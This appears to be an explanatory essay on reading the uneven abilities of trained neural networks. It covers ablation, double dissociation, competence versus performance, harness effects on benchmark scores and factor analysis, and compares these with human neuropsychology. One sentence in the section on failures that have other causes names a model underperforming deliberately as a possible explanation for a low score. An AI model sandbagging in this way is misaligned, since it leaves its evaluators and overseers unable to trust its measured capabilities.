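# Reading the uneven abilities of trained neural networks: selective impairment, modules and the comparison with human development

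## Background: networks, profiles and impairments

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts. The best-known examples today are large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Neural networks have uneven abilities. A network may translate well but add badly, and when researchers switch off a small part of it, it may still translate well but lose most of its ability to add.

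In people, strokes, operations and head injuries sometimes take away one mental ability and leave others almost intact, and physicians have drawn conclusions from such cases for two centuries. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces this reasoning to the physician Bouillaud, who proposed in 1825 that two activities are functionally separate if something can disrupt either one without the other. Researchers now reason in much the same way about networks, using a pattern of scores to infer how the system works inside. The question is which steps in this inference are sound, and whether the steps that are sound for people are also sound for networks.

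### How a network learns

A neural network is built from units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87. The activation function in this example is an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and the unit's output is 0.70.

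Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single simple unit cannot compute "exclusive or", which means giving a 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Three units in two layers can do it, because the two in the first layer recode the inputs so that the last one can separate those that should give a 1 from those that should not. Even this simple ability therefore depends on several units together. Modern networks stack many layers, each of which takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs.

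Training starts from random weights. The procedure feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a single number that is larger the worse the output was. For a language model the loss on one prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token (the word or word piece) that actually came next. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight: how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step against its slope:

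new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose the right output for the textbook's unit had been 1. Its loss would then be −ln 0.70, or about 0.35. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to roughly 0.35, 0.48 and 0.93 and the bias to 0.80. The third weight hardly changes because its input was only 0.1. The output for the same inputs rises to 0.79, and the loss falls to 0.23. Training a large network takes a great many such steps, each on a batch of examples. The designers choose the loss, the examples and the layout of the layers, but nobody decides which unit will do what, so researchers have to find out how the finished network is organised internally.

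A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one moment in training, and a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers), with ten runs at each size. Every run took 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000. Runs of the same size shared their code, settings and text collection but had different seeds, which set the starting weights and how the text was grouped into batches.

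At a given size, the ten runs mostly had similar accuracy, although two of the 410-million-parameter runs stood out as abnormal. The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, settled at about 0.5 between seeds. Two networks with the same design and nearly the same score can therefore get different questions right, so a result from one run can't be assumed to hold for others until someone repeats it on them.

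### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models use a design called the transformer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as a set of columns, one for each token of the text. At the bottom of each column, the network turns the token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer of 2017). The vector then passes up through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream. A component "reads from" the stream when it takes the current vector as input, and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output.

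Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a weight for the current token and every token before it, transforms their vectors, and writes the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. In the textbook's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" can draw heavily on the vectors for "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun might refer to. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, eight in the original design.

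The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. One set of weights maps the stream onto a wider row of units, called neurons (2,048 in the original transformer), an activation function acts on each unit, and a second set of weights maps the result back. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use "neuron" only for a value that has just passed through an activation function applied to each number separately. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation sets how much of that vector is added to the stream. Neurons share only their name with brain cells, for historical reasons.

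Since everything enters the stream by addition, the final vector is a plain sum:

final vector = token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all feed-forward layers

Ablation, which means switching off or replacing a part to see what changes, takes advantage of this layout because a researcher can delete one term of the sum and run the rest. *Weight Patching* (2026), which presents a method for locating the source of a behaviour, uses single heads and single neurons as its basic units of intervention. The terms still depend on one another. The residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition, and every component takes as input what earlier ones have added. Deleting a head in block 5 therefore removes that head's term and also changes the input to every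 later component.

A piece of information may also lie along a direction, which is a fixed mixture of many numbers, rather than in one neuron or one number of the stream. A set of such directions is called a subspace. Ferrando and colleagues explain why single neurons are still a reasonable place to look. In a purely linear layer, one could rotate all the values and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the output, so no single value would have a privileged meaning. The activation function breaks that symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that a neuron means something by itself.

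### Impairments and dissociations

A capability profile is the pattern of a system's scores across many different tasks. A selective impairment is a profile in which one ability is lost or weak while others are at or near their normal level. Suppose researchers test a language model on subject-verb agreement and on adding two-digit numbers, and guessing would score close to zero on both tests. They then remove one part from a copy of the model, P, and a different part from another copy, Q. The scores in this table are invented.

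| System | Verb agreement (%) | Addition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95 | 92 |
| Damaged copy P | 93 | 41 |
| Damaged copy Q | 38 | 90 |

Copy P shows a dissociation, because damage has impaired addition and spared verb agreement. Copy Q shows the reverse, and the two copies together make a double dissociation. If P had scored about 40 on both tests, the result would have been an association, which means two impairments that occur together. P's scores alone might simply reflect that addition is the more demanding task and suffers first from damage of any kind. Copy Q's scores make that explanation harder to defend, but concluding that the two tasks depend on separate parts is a further, disputed step.

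Davies describes the classic human pair, from memory research, in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Surgeons removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from a patient known as HM. Afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards. A head injury damaged the left parietal lobe of another patient, KF. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, but he committed new word pairs to long-term memory at a normal rate.

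Whether two scores count as a dissociation depends on how "impaired" is defined. Bates and colleagues complain that researchers often judge high and low scores by eye. A fixed cut-off is better but not sufficient. With the boundary at 80, a patient who scores 81 on one test and 79 on the other would show a dissociation. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, in *Wanted* (2003), therefore proposed definitions based on statistical inference, which require both a deficit and a significant difference between the patient's two scores. The normal level is easier to establish for a network, because researchers can run the same test on the intact model, whereas clinicians rarely have a patient's scores from before the injury and have to estimate the normal level from other people.

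### Three profiles that are easily confused

Somebody who sees only P's row, 93 and 41, cannot tell how those scores came about. They could equally come from a model that lost a part, an undamaged model that was always poor at addition, or a checkpoint from the middle of training. Each history leads to a different conclusion, which needs its own support.

A gap between an intact model's scores on two tests can reflect how hard the tests are as well as which abilities they require, though the usual conclusion is that an ability is missing. All five sizes of the PolyPythias networks beat chance on ARC Easy and SciQ, two sets of science questions, but were at chance on ARC Challenge and on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are both science tests and differ mainly in how hard the questions are, so the WinoGrande result may also reflect difficulty rather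 than a missing ability. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, make the general point that neither errors nor high scores always establish whether a model has a competence.

Comparing a model's scores before and after damage is an experiment, so it can support a causal claim that an intact model's scores cannot. The fall from 92 to 41 shows that something in the removed part mattered for addition. It does not establish that the part is *for* addition, or that addition and grammar have separate parts, though people go on to draw these conclusions.

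A series of checkpoints can suggest the order in which abilities develop. Van der Wal and colleagues found that their networks began to learn grammatical gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000, whereas accuracy on the question sets improved most after step 1,000. The later ability may build on the earlier one, but the same order would appear if gender agreement were merely easier or if the training text contained more examples of it. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell in every model size except the largest, although the networks had not been damaged. The researchers connect this fall with earlier work on small models, which attributes it to a mismatch between the size of a model's internal vectors and the demands of its output layer. A low score at the last checkpoint may therefore reflect an ability that was stronger earlier in training.

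A small simulation by McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, shows how badly inferences can go wrong when different histories of impairment are confused. They trained a three-layer network to produce English past tenses, both regular forms such as "liked" and exceptions. The intact network got 100% of both right. In a second condition, they removed 80% of the connections before training, and the trained network got 75% of the regular verbs and 22% of the exceptions right. In a third, they kept all the connections but deleted the regular ending from the training examples 60% of the time, to imitate a child who often fails to hear the faint final sound. That network got 38% of the regular verbs and 97% of the exceptions right.

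Judged by the scores, this is as clean a double dissociation as P and Q. But a single network had learned both the rule and the exceptions, and in the third condition no part was missing because the fault lay in the examples. A reader who took the result for damage to a finished network might still look for one part that handles the rule and another that handles the exceptions. McClelland and Lupyan do not claim that the simulation is an adequate model of any real children, but it doesn't have to be one to show that a reader can't tell from the scores when the trouble began or whether it lay in the network at all.

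### The human comparisons

Three fields of research on people supply the comparisons. Cognitive neuropsychology, which took shape in the 1960s, studies adults whose brains were normal until an injury, and uses the abilities they have lost and kept to test theories of the normal mind. Davies lists among its working assumptions that damage can remove components of the mind but cannot add new ones, so the rest keeps working as before, as far as the loss allows. The natural counterpart of such a patient is a trained network with a part switched off. A second field studies children with developmental disorders, such as a language impairment present from the start. For these children, it is much less safe to assume that the rest of the mind works normally. McClelland and Lupyan agree with the psychologists Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith that learning after early damage also shapes the parts that the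 damage did not touch. The nearer counterpart here is a network that had a fault before its training began.

The third field, the study of typical child development, records which abilities children acquire, at what age and in what order. Researchers compare its findings with the checkpoints of a training run. A PolyPythias network's progress is measured in training steps of about two million tokens of text each, which do not correspond to a child's age in months or years.

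## What test scores show about abilities

A capability profile consists of scores, each from one test taken under one set of conditions. The scores measure a system's performance. Its capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, which the test may not have provided. Linguists and psychologists usually call capability "competence", following Noam Chomsky, who distinguished it from performance in 1965. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he argued that performance may misrepresent competence because researchers administer tasks differently to people and to machines.

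Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can do well on a test without competence by cheating, or know the subject and fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models usually look for reasons to discount a model's success but accept its failure as evidence that it lacks competence.

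*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses a high jumper to explain why capability is worth estimating. We can predict that an athlete will fail at three metres if we know that she can clear two, but not if we know only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because that figure depends on how high the bars were. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) supports predictions about an ability only if it has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its users take it to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities.

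### Failures that have other causes

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but a researcher first has to rule out other explanations. The test may also have required something else, the test conditions may have lacked something the model needed, another process in the network may have interfered, or the model may have underperformed deliberately.

Researchers can find a test's extra requirements by measuring one ability in two ways. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) reports such comparisons for 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, Hu and Frank showed a model two sentences, one ending in "bought that chair" and the other in "bought that chairs", and asked it to answer 1 or 2 according to which was more correct. They also compared the probabilities the model gave to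 the two sentences, without asking a question. Both methods draw on knowledge of grammar, but the question also requires the model to interpret an instruction and report a judgement. Hu and Frank made the same comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared writing out an answer with choosing among given answers.

For three of the four kinds of problem, they measured the gap between the methods in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of correct answers. A model that got 90% on the less demanding version and 75% on the more demanding one would have a gap of ln 9 − ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap tended to narrow as models got larger, so the extra demands hid more of what the smaller models could do. This effect was statistically significant for word prediction, analogies and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for trick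 problems, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more. In the Pythia family of models, the gap hardly changed with size on analogies, trick problems or grammar.

Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. On analogies and word prediction, the model performed better earlier in training when tested with the less demanding method. When an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on the test.

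Adding a demand to a test is different from making it more difficult. Bigger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a demand even if the arithmetic stays the same. Hu and Frank concede that their notion of a demand is informal, and what counts as an extra demand depends on what one wants to measure. Someone interested in grammar can disregard a model's failure to reply with a 1 or a 2, but someone who wants the model to mark essays can't, because following the instruction is then part of the job.

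In a false-belief test, a character is mistaken about something, and the person or model tested has to work out what the character thinks or will do. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model, which has not been further trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format but still show this ability in the probabilities it gives to different endings.

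Comparisons between models and people are misleading when the two are tested under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models at subject-verb agreement across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

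It can be hard to decide whether a task's demand is part of the ability being tested or extra to it. In one kind of letter puzzle, ABC turns into ABD, and the task is to change MNO in the same way. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the models' scores fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf add that people have to keep track of positions too, but can look back at the printed alphabet. In their view, a model can fail a task and still have the competence if the cause of the failure lies outside the parts of the system that produce its successes. Scores alone can't establish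 where the cause lies, but the counting explanation can be tested. If it is right, a model with a counting tool should do about as well on a shuffled alphabet as on the ordinary one.

Test conditions can also limit how much a model computes before it answers. A transformer that has to reply at once makes a single pass through its layers, and theoretical work shows that one pass is too little for many problems that need a sequence of steps. When prompted to think step by step, a model writes out intermediate steps, reads them as part of its input, and often does much better. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation as many times as the researchers choose. Millière and Rathkopf show how it handled one item from WinoGrande, the pronoun test on which the PolyPythias networks stayed at chance. In this item, someone making lamps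 by putting glow sticks into jars has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the answer, and after more repetitions it favoured "glow sticks". A change on one item with two possible answers could be luck, but the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with the number of repetitions.

A network may even contain a working solution that its score does not reflect. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on clock arithmetic, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. The networks developed a circuit (a small part of the computation that is enough for the task) that solved the problem in general. They also kept memorised answers to the training examples, which interfered with their performance on new examples until further training removed the memorised answers.

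### One model, two harnesses

A benchmark in which the model acts over many turns needs a harness, a program that passes observations to the model and returns its moves. One such benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. In September 2026 the benchmark's makers published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest language model, under two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long.

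The headline scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. They came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the rows of the full table give a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
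| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, though the 17.5% score alone would probably suggest otherwise. The same model scored 98.0% with the adapter at the same effort setting, and the earlier work that the adapter carried over was the model's own. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

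The Standard score is still informative, though. ARC Prize argues that its harness provides all the information a player needs and leaves the model to decide what to preserve, and that a truly general system should cope with this. Choosing what to write down is arguably an ability too, and by that measure Astra was much further from perfect. But the people who supplied the human baseline kept their train of thought from one move to the next, so the adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn such games as people do.

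OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to the problem in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later measurements on Astra are consistent with this result. Sol's new score was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester, so changing the settings did not remove all of the model's shortfall.

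Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrects the news site's own coverage, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol, but a smaller one.

### Skills that depend on the language

In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play each other at simple games, with only the language differing between them. One copy might receive the instructions and the state of play in German, for example, and the other in English. They ran 518,400 matches across three models of about 4 billion parameters, eight languages and six games. Their measure is wins minus losses, divided by the number of matches, which should be close to zero if the language makes no difference.

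In noughts and crosses, the model Gemma did worst in German, with an average margin of −0.22 against the other languages. When Cheng and colleagues kept the game in German but had the model do its intermediate reasoning in English, the margin rose to +0.20. With English throughout, it was +0.25. Switching the reasoning to English therefore closed 0.42 of the 0.47 gap, or 89%. The model already had the skill, and most of its weakness in German came from the reasoning stage.

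The game of Nim gives more direct evidence, because it has a complete winning strategy and the researchers could check whether the models mentioned it. Two of the models, Qwen and Ministral, mentioned the strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew, and also played the best first move less often. Most of the remaining mentions came from the few games in which the model had switched to a Latin script partway through its reasoning. So the models had learned the strategy but had trouble retrieving it when reasoning in Arabic or Hebrew. Reasoning in English doesn't remove every such weakness. In a simplified form of poker, switching the reasoning language closed at most half of an already tiny gap. Larger models might also depend less on the language.

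### Tests designed for patients

Clinicians use neuropsychological tests to find selective impairments in people, but a model's low score on one may not reflect the same kind of deficit. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave three of these tests to ten vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker finds the missing piece of a grid of patterns. In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker looks for tokens hidden in boxes and should not reopen a box without reason. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the test-taker must work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes without warning.

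On the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with pictures alone and 0.989 when a text description accompanied them, although the text added no information. Because GPT-5 did the same search almost perfectly with text, poor working memory can't explain its lower score, though a clinician might suspect it in a person who scored 0.631. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble manipulating information that is already in front of them. Trouble reading the pictures would explain the jump equally well.

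They try to distinguish misreading the display from losing track of the search by sorting errors. Naming a box that does not exist suggests the first, and reopening an empty box suggests the second. The weaker models made relatively more reading errors, and the stronger models made relatively more tracking errors. The sorting is imperfect, since a model that misreads the display may also reopen an empty box.

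The box test also measures something slightly different in a model than in a person. Eleven human participants averaged 0.900 from memory and 0.981 when they could see the record of their moves, so the hard part for them was remembering. The models always had the full record, because they retain nothing between turns unless the harness supplies it again. On Raven's matrices, people got about 44% right in a version made of symbols, against a published human average of 81% for the pictures, while the models did better with symbols than with pictures. A researcher who used only one format would find a deficit in either the people or the models, depending on the format.

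A score from a single run may also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over three identical runs. In the box and card tests, the researchers limited the models to 4,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, and this limit on computation may have lowered some scores.

### High scores without the ability

Like a cheating student, a model may reproduce remembered answers if its training text contains the test questions, a problem called contamination. Kearns cites studies in which seemingly meaningless changes, such as different names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Psychological tests are especially vulnerable to contamination because, as Prunty and colleagues note, they are usually short and the training text probably includes them or close imitations. A model may therefore score well on a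 false-belief test by matching a familiar story, and may fail on a new one.

Even without contamination, a benchmark may reward an ability other than the one in its title. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, investigated this by ablation. For each of ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning or factual recall, they wrote a set of 2,000 questions with the help of another language model. They found the feed-forward weights in an 8-billion-parameter model that mattered most for each set, and set the top 1% or so to zero. They then measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared on each benchmark:

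impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance)

If a model fell from 80% to 58% on a test with four options, where guessing gives 25%, the impact would be the 22-point drop divided by the 55 points above chance, or 0.4. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the weights for factual recall and for understanding relations between things in a text had the largest impacts, while those for quantitative reasoning had only a moderate one. This suggests that "mathematics" is an incomplete description of what GSM8K measures. However, the finding depends on the construct validity of Kim and colleagues' ten question sets, which, like the benchmarks, have to measure the abilities they are meant to measure.

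A model that reaches a high score by a strange method may still have the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from the human one. Suppose one network adds by looking up memorised sums and another uses an algorithm that no person uses. The first fails on sums it hasn't memorised, while the second works on all of them. Only the second is competent at addition, because competence depends on how far a method extends to new cases. It can also be hard to tell which mechanism a task needs. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that some visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback mechanisms, contrary to earlier suggestions.

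Researchers may also hold models to a standard that people would not meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging non-human systems against an inflated picture of human competence. In studies of grammar, this would mean demanding near-perfect accuracy from a network while excusing people's mistakes as performance errors. Researchers can avoid this by testing people on the same items under matched conditions and counting their errors too.

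### What a common factor means

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a statistical method for describing such patterns. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, computes how strongly each pair of tests correlates across the models, and looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations. With a single factor, and with every test's scores rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the description is:

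model's score on a test = test's loading × model's factor value + remainder specific to that test

A test's loading measures how closely its scores follow the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance (the spread of scores between models) that the factor accounts for. The correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. If every test had a loading of 0.87, each pair would correlate at about 0.75, and the factor would account for about 75% of the variance.

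Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. They interpret it as "general capability" and infer that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing.

In an earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that three factors described the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did, although the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. The factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. They describe the fit as somewhat poor, which is unsurprising with so few models, but a second method that works better with small samples also produced three factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) also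 applied factor models to benchmark results, and Haznitrama and colleagues cite both papers as evidence of common factors.

The number of factors depends on which tests and models go into the table. Burnell and colleagues included several direct measures of how well a model predicts text, and these formed the core of the language-modelling factor. Their sample also mixed base models with models that had extra training in following instructions. Those with the extra training tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), so the separation between the two factors may partly reflect how companies had trained their products. The names of the factors are also interpretations. For example, a toxic-comment detection task that one of the researchers had classified as comprehension loaded at 0.83 on the reasoning factor.

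Kearns argues that a dominant factor largely reflects the size of the models. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so an analysis that leaves out size will find a factor that tracks it. Burnell and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as all three of their factors correlated with the logarithm of model size (0.70, 0.49 and 0.51). When Kearns included size in a statistical model of a large set of public leaderboard results, the problematic dominant factor disappeared and the statistical model fitted better for its complexity. Studies of people have no equally powerful design variable to include.

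### Thomson's sampling model

More than a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained the correlations between people's test results by a general factor of intelligence, and Godfrey Thomson replied that the same correlations could arise without any general mechanism. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces the modern debate about general intelligence to their dispute.

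Thomson's alternative can be illustrated with language models in place of people. Suppose that performance depends on 1,000 small elements, such as stored facts or minor skills. Their strengths vary from model to model, independently and with equal variance, so a model that is strong in one element is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test draws on 500 elements chosen at random, and a model's score is the sum of their strengths.

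Any two tests will then have about 250 elements in common. The covariance of two sums of independent elements (how far they vary together) comes only from the shared elements, so it is 250 times the variance of one element. The variance of each test is 500 times that amount. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, since both tests have the same variance:

correlation = 250 / 500 = 0.5

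If one test draws on a proportion p of the elements and another on a proportion q, their expected correlation is √(p × q). A single factor on which the tests had loadings of √p and √q would produce the same correlation. Factor analysis will therefore yield one common factor, and if p = 0.5 for every test, that factor will account for half the variance. To get the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found, each benchmark would have to draw on three quarters of the elements.

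Yet this model has no general component. If each of ten tests uses half of the 1,000 elements, the expected number common to all ten is 1,000 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one. If each test uses three quarters of them, the expected number is still only about 56. The factor does summarize the correlations, but it doesn't correspond to any part of any system.

Thomson's assumption of independence surely fails in real networks, because more training strengthens many elements at once. That would raise the correlations further without requiring a general mechanism. But the sampling model doesn't show that language models lack such a mechanism. A component that every task uses would also produce a common factor, and it's impossible to tell from correlations between scores which explanation is right.

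Dhar and colleagues want to abandon "realism", their name for the belief that benchmark success reflects a real inner property. They propose evaluating generality instead, which they first define as a model's average performance over a specified range of tasks. They then argue that an evaluation must also describe how success declines as tasks get harder, because two models with the same average may differ in whether they fail on easy or hard tasks. This is close to Prunty and colleagues' example of a high jumper, whose capability is the height at which she starts to fail. One can predict performance this way without assuming that a single inner quantity lies behind all the scores.

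### Differences between models and parts inside one

Factor analysis has another limit, which a larger sample would not remove. It uses differences between models, whereas a claim about separate parts concerns the inside of one model. For example, a company might sell three systems, each made of two unconnected networks, one for grammar and one for arithmetic. In the larger systems, both networks have more parameters and more training. The scores in this example are invented.

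| System | Grammar (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 40 |
| Medium | 75 | 60 |
| Large | 90 | 80 |
| Large, without its arithmetic network | 90 | 0 |

The two scores correlate perfectly across the three intact systems, and a single factor accounts for all the variance. But the last row shows that the abilities are almost completely separate.

Conversely, suppose that performance on both the grammar and arithmetic tests depends mostly on one component, which is equally good in every model. The component then adds nothing to the differences between models, so factor analysis can't detect it. Those differences might come from the training texts, which contain more literature for some models and more equations for others. Grammar and arithmetic scores would then be uncorrelated across the models, or even negatively correlated, and a factor analysis would suggest two independent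 abilities, even though removing the shared component would ruin both.

Burnell and colleagues show that the capabilities of the models in their sample do not all vary together. This finding helps researchers choose benchmarks and predict scores. But to find out whether two abilities depend on the same part of a model, they have to compare the model with an altered copy of itself, as Kim and colleagues did.

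## Inferring separate parts from double dissociations

Neuropsychologists studying brain damage have valued the double dissociation more than any other pattern. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the notion in 1955. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight, and Teuber wanted to know whether this region serves vision in particular. Finding that touch survives the same damage would not be enough. He also wanted a patient with damage elsewhere who could no longer tell things apart by touch but still could by sight.

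Cognitive neuropsychologists later stopped requiring the two injuries to be in different places. As Davies explains, they use double dissociations to support claims about components of the mind, wherever these are in the brain.

### The premises

In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. The mind consists of partly independent components.
2. Damage can weaken or remove components, but it doesn't add new ones or reorganise the rest.
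3. All normal people have the same components, connected in the same way.
4. One patient is impaired at task A but not at task B, and another is impaired at B but not at A.
5. A difference in difficulty could explain one of these patterns, but not both.
6. Nothing else could explain both, except damage to a component that only A needs and to another that only B needs.
7. Therefore the normal mind has a component that only A needs and another that only B needs.

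The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions about damage and shared architecture in 1986. Under the assumption about damage, a patient may find a new way of doing a task, but only by using components that were already there. The argument needs a shared architecture because its evidence comes from two people. If HM's memory had been organised differently from KF's before their injuries, the two cases could not be combined to describe one normal memory. Two copies of a trained network meet this condition exactly, since they have the same weights, but two networks trained from different random seeds may not.

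Teuber called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof", but in 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out that the conclusion does not follow logically. Since then, the dispute has been mostly about premise 6. Premise 5 is sound if we are careful about what counts as a double dissociation.

### One resource and two tasks

In a 1988 book, Tim Shallice used the term "resource artefact" for a dissociation that arises only because one task is more demanding than the other. His example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Both tasks use the same component, and damage reduces its capacity, leaving enough for common words but not for rare ones.

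Suppose the intact component supplies 100 units of a resource, and task A needs 30 units and task B needs 70. An injury that leaves 50 units will abolish B and spare A. No injury can abolish A and spare B, because any amount too small for A is also too small for B.

Performance usually declines gradually, so the comparison needs more care. In the invented example below, scores on both tasks improve as the resource grows, but at different rates.

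| Resource left | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 98 | 80 |
| 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 40 | 15 | 40 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 |

Performance on task A holds up under moderate damage and then drops sharply, while performance on B declines steadily, so the two curves cross. A patient with 60 units of the shared resource left does 30 points better on A than on B. Another with 40 units does 25 points better on B than on A. A single resource can therefore produce a double dissociation, if a researcher defines one by comparing each patient's two scores with each other.

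But the patient with 60 units outscores the other on both tasks, and with a single resource this has to be so. If patient 1 beats patient 2 on A, patient 1 must have more of the resource, because scores on A never fall as the resource grows. Scores on B never fall either, so patient 1 must do at least as well on B:

A(r₁) > A(r₂) implies r₁ > r₂, which implies B(r₁) ≥ B(r₂)

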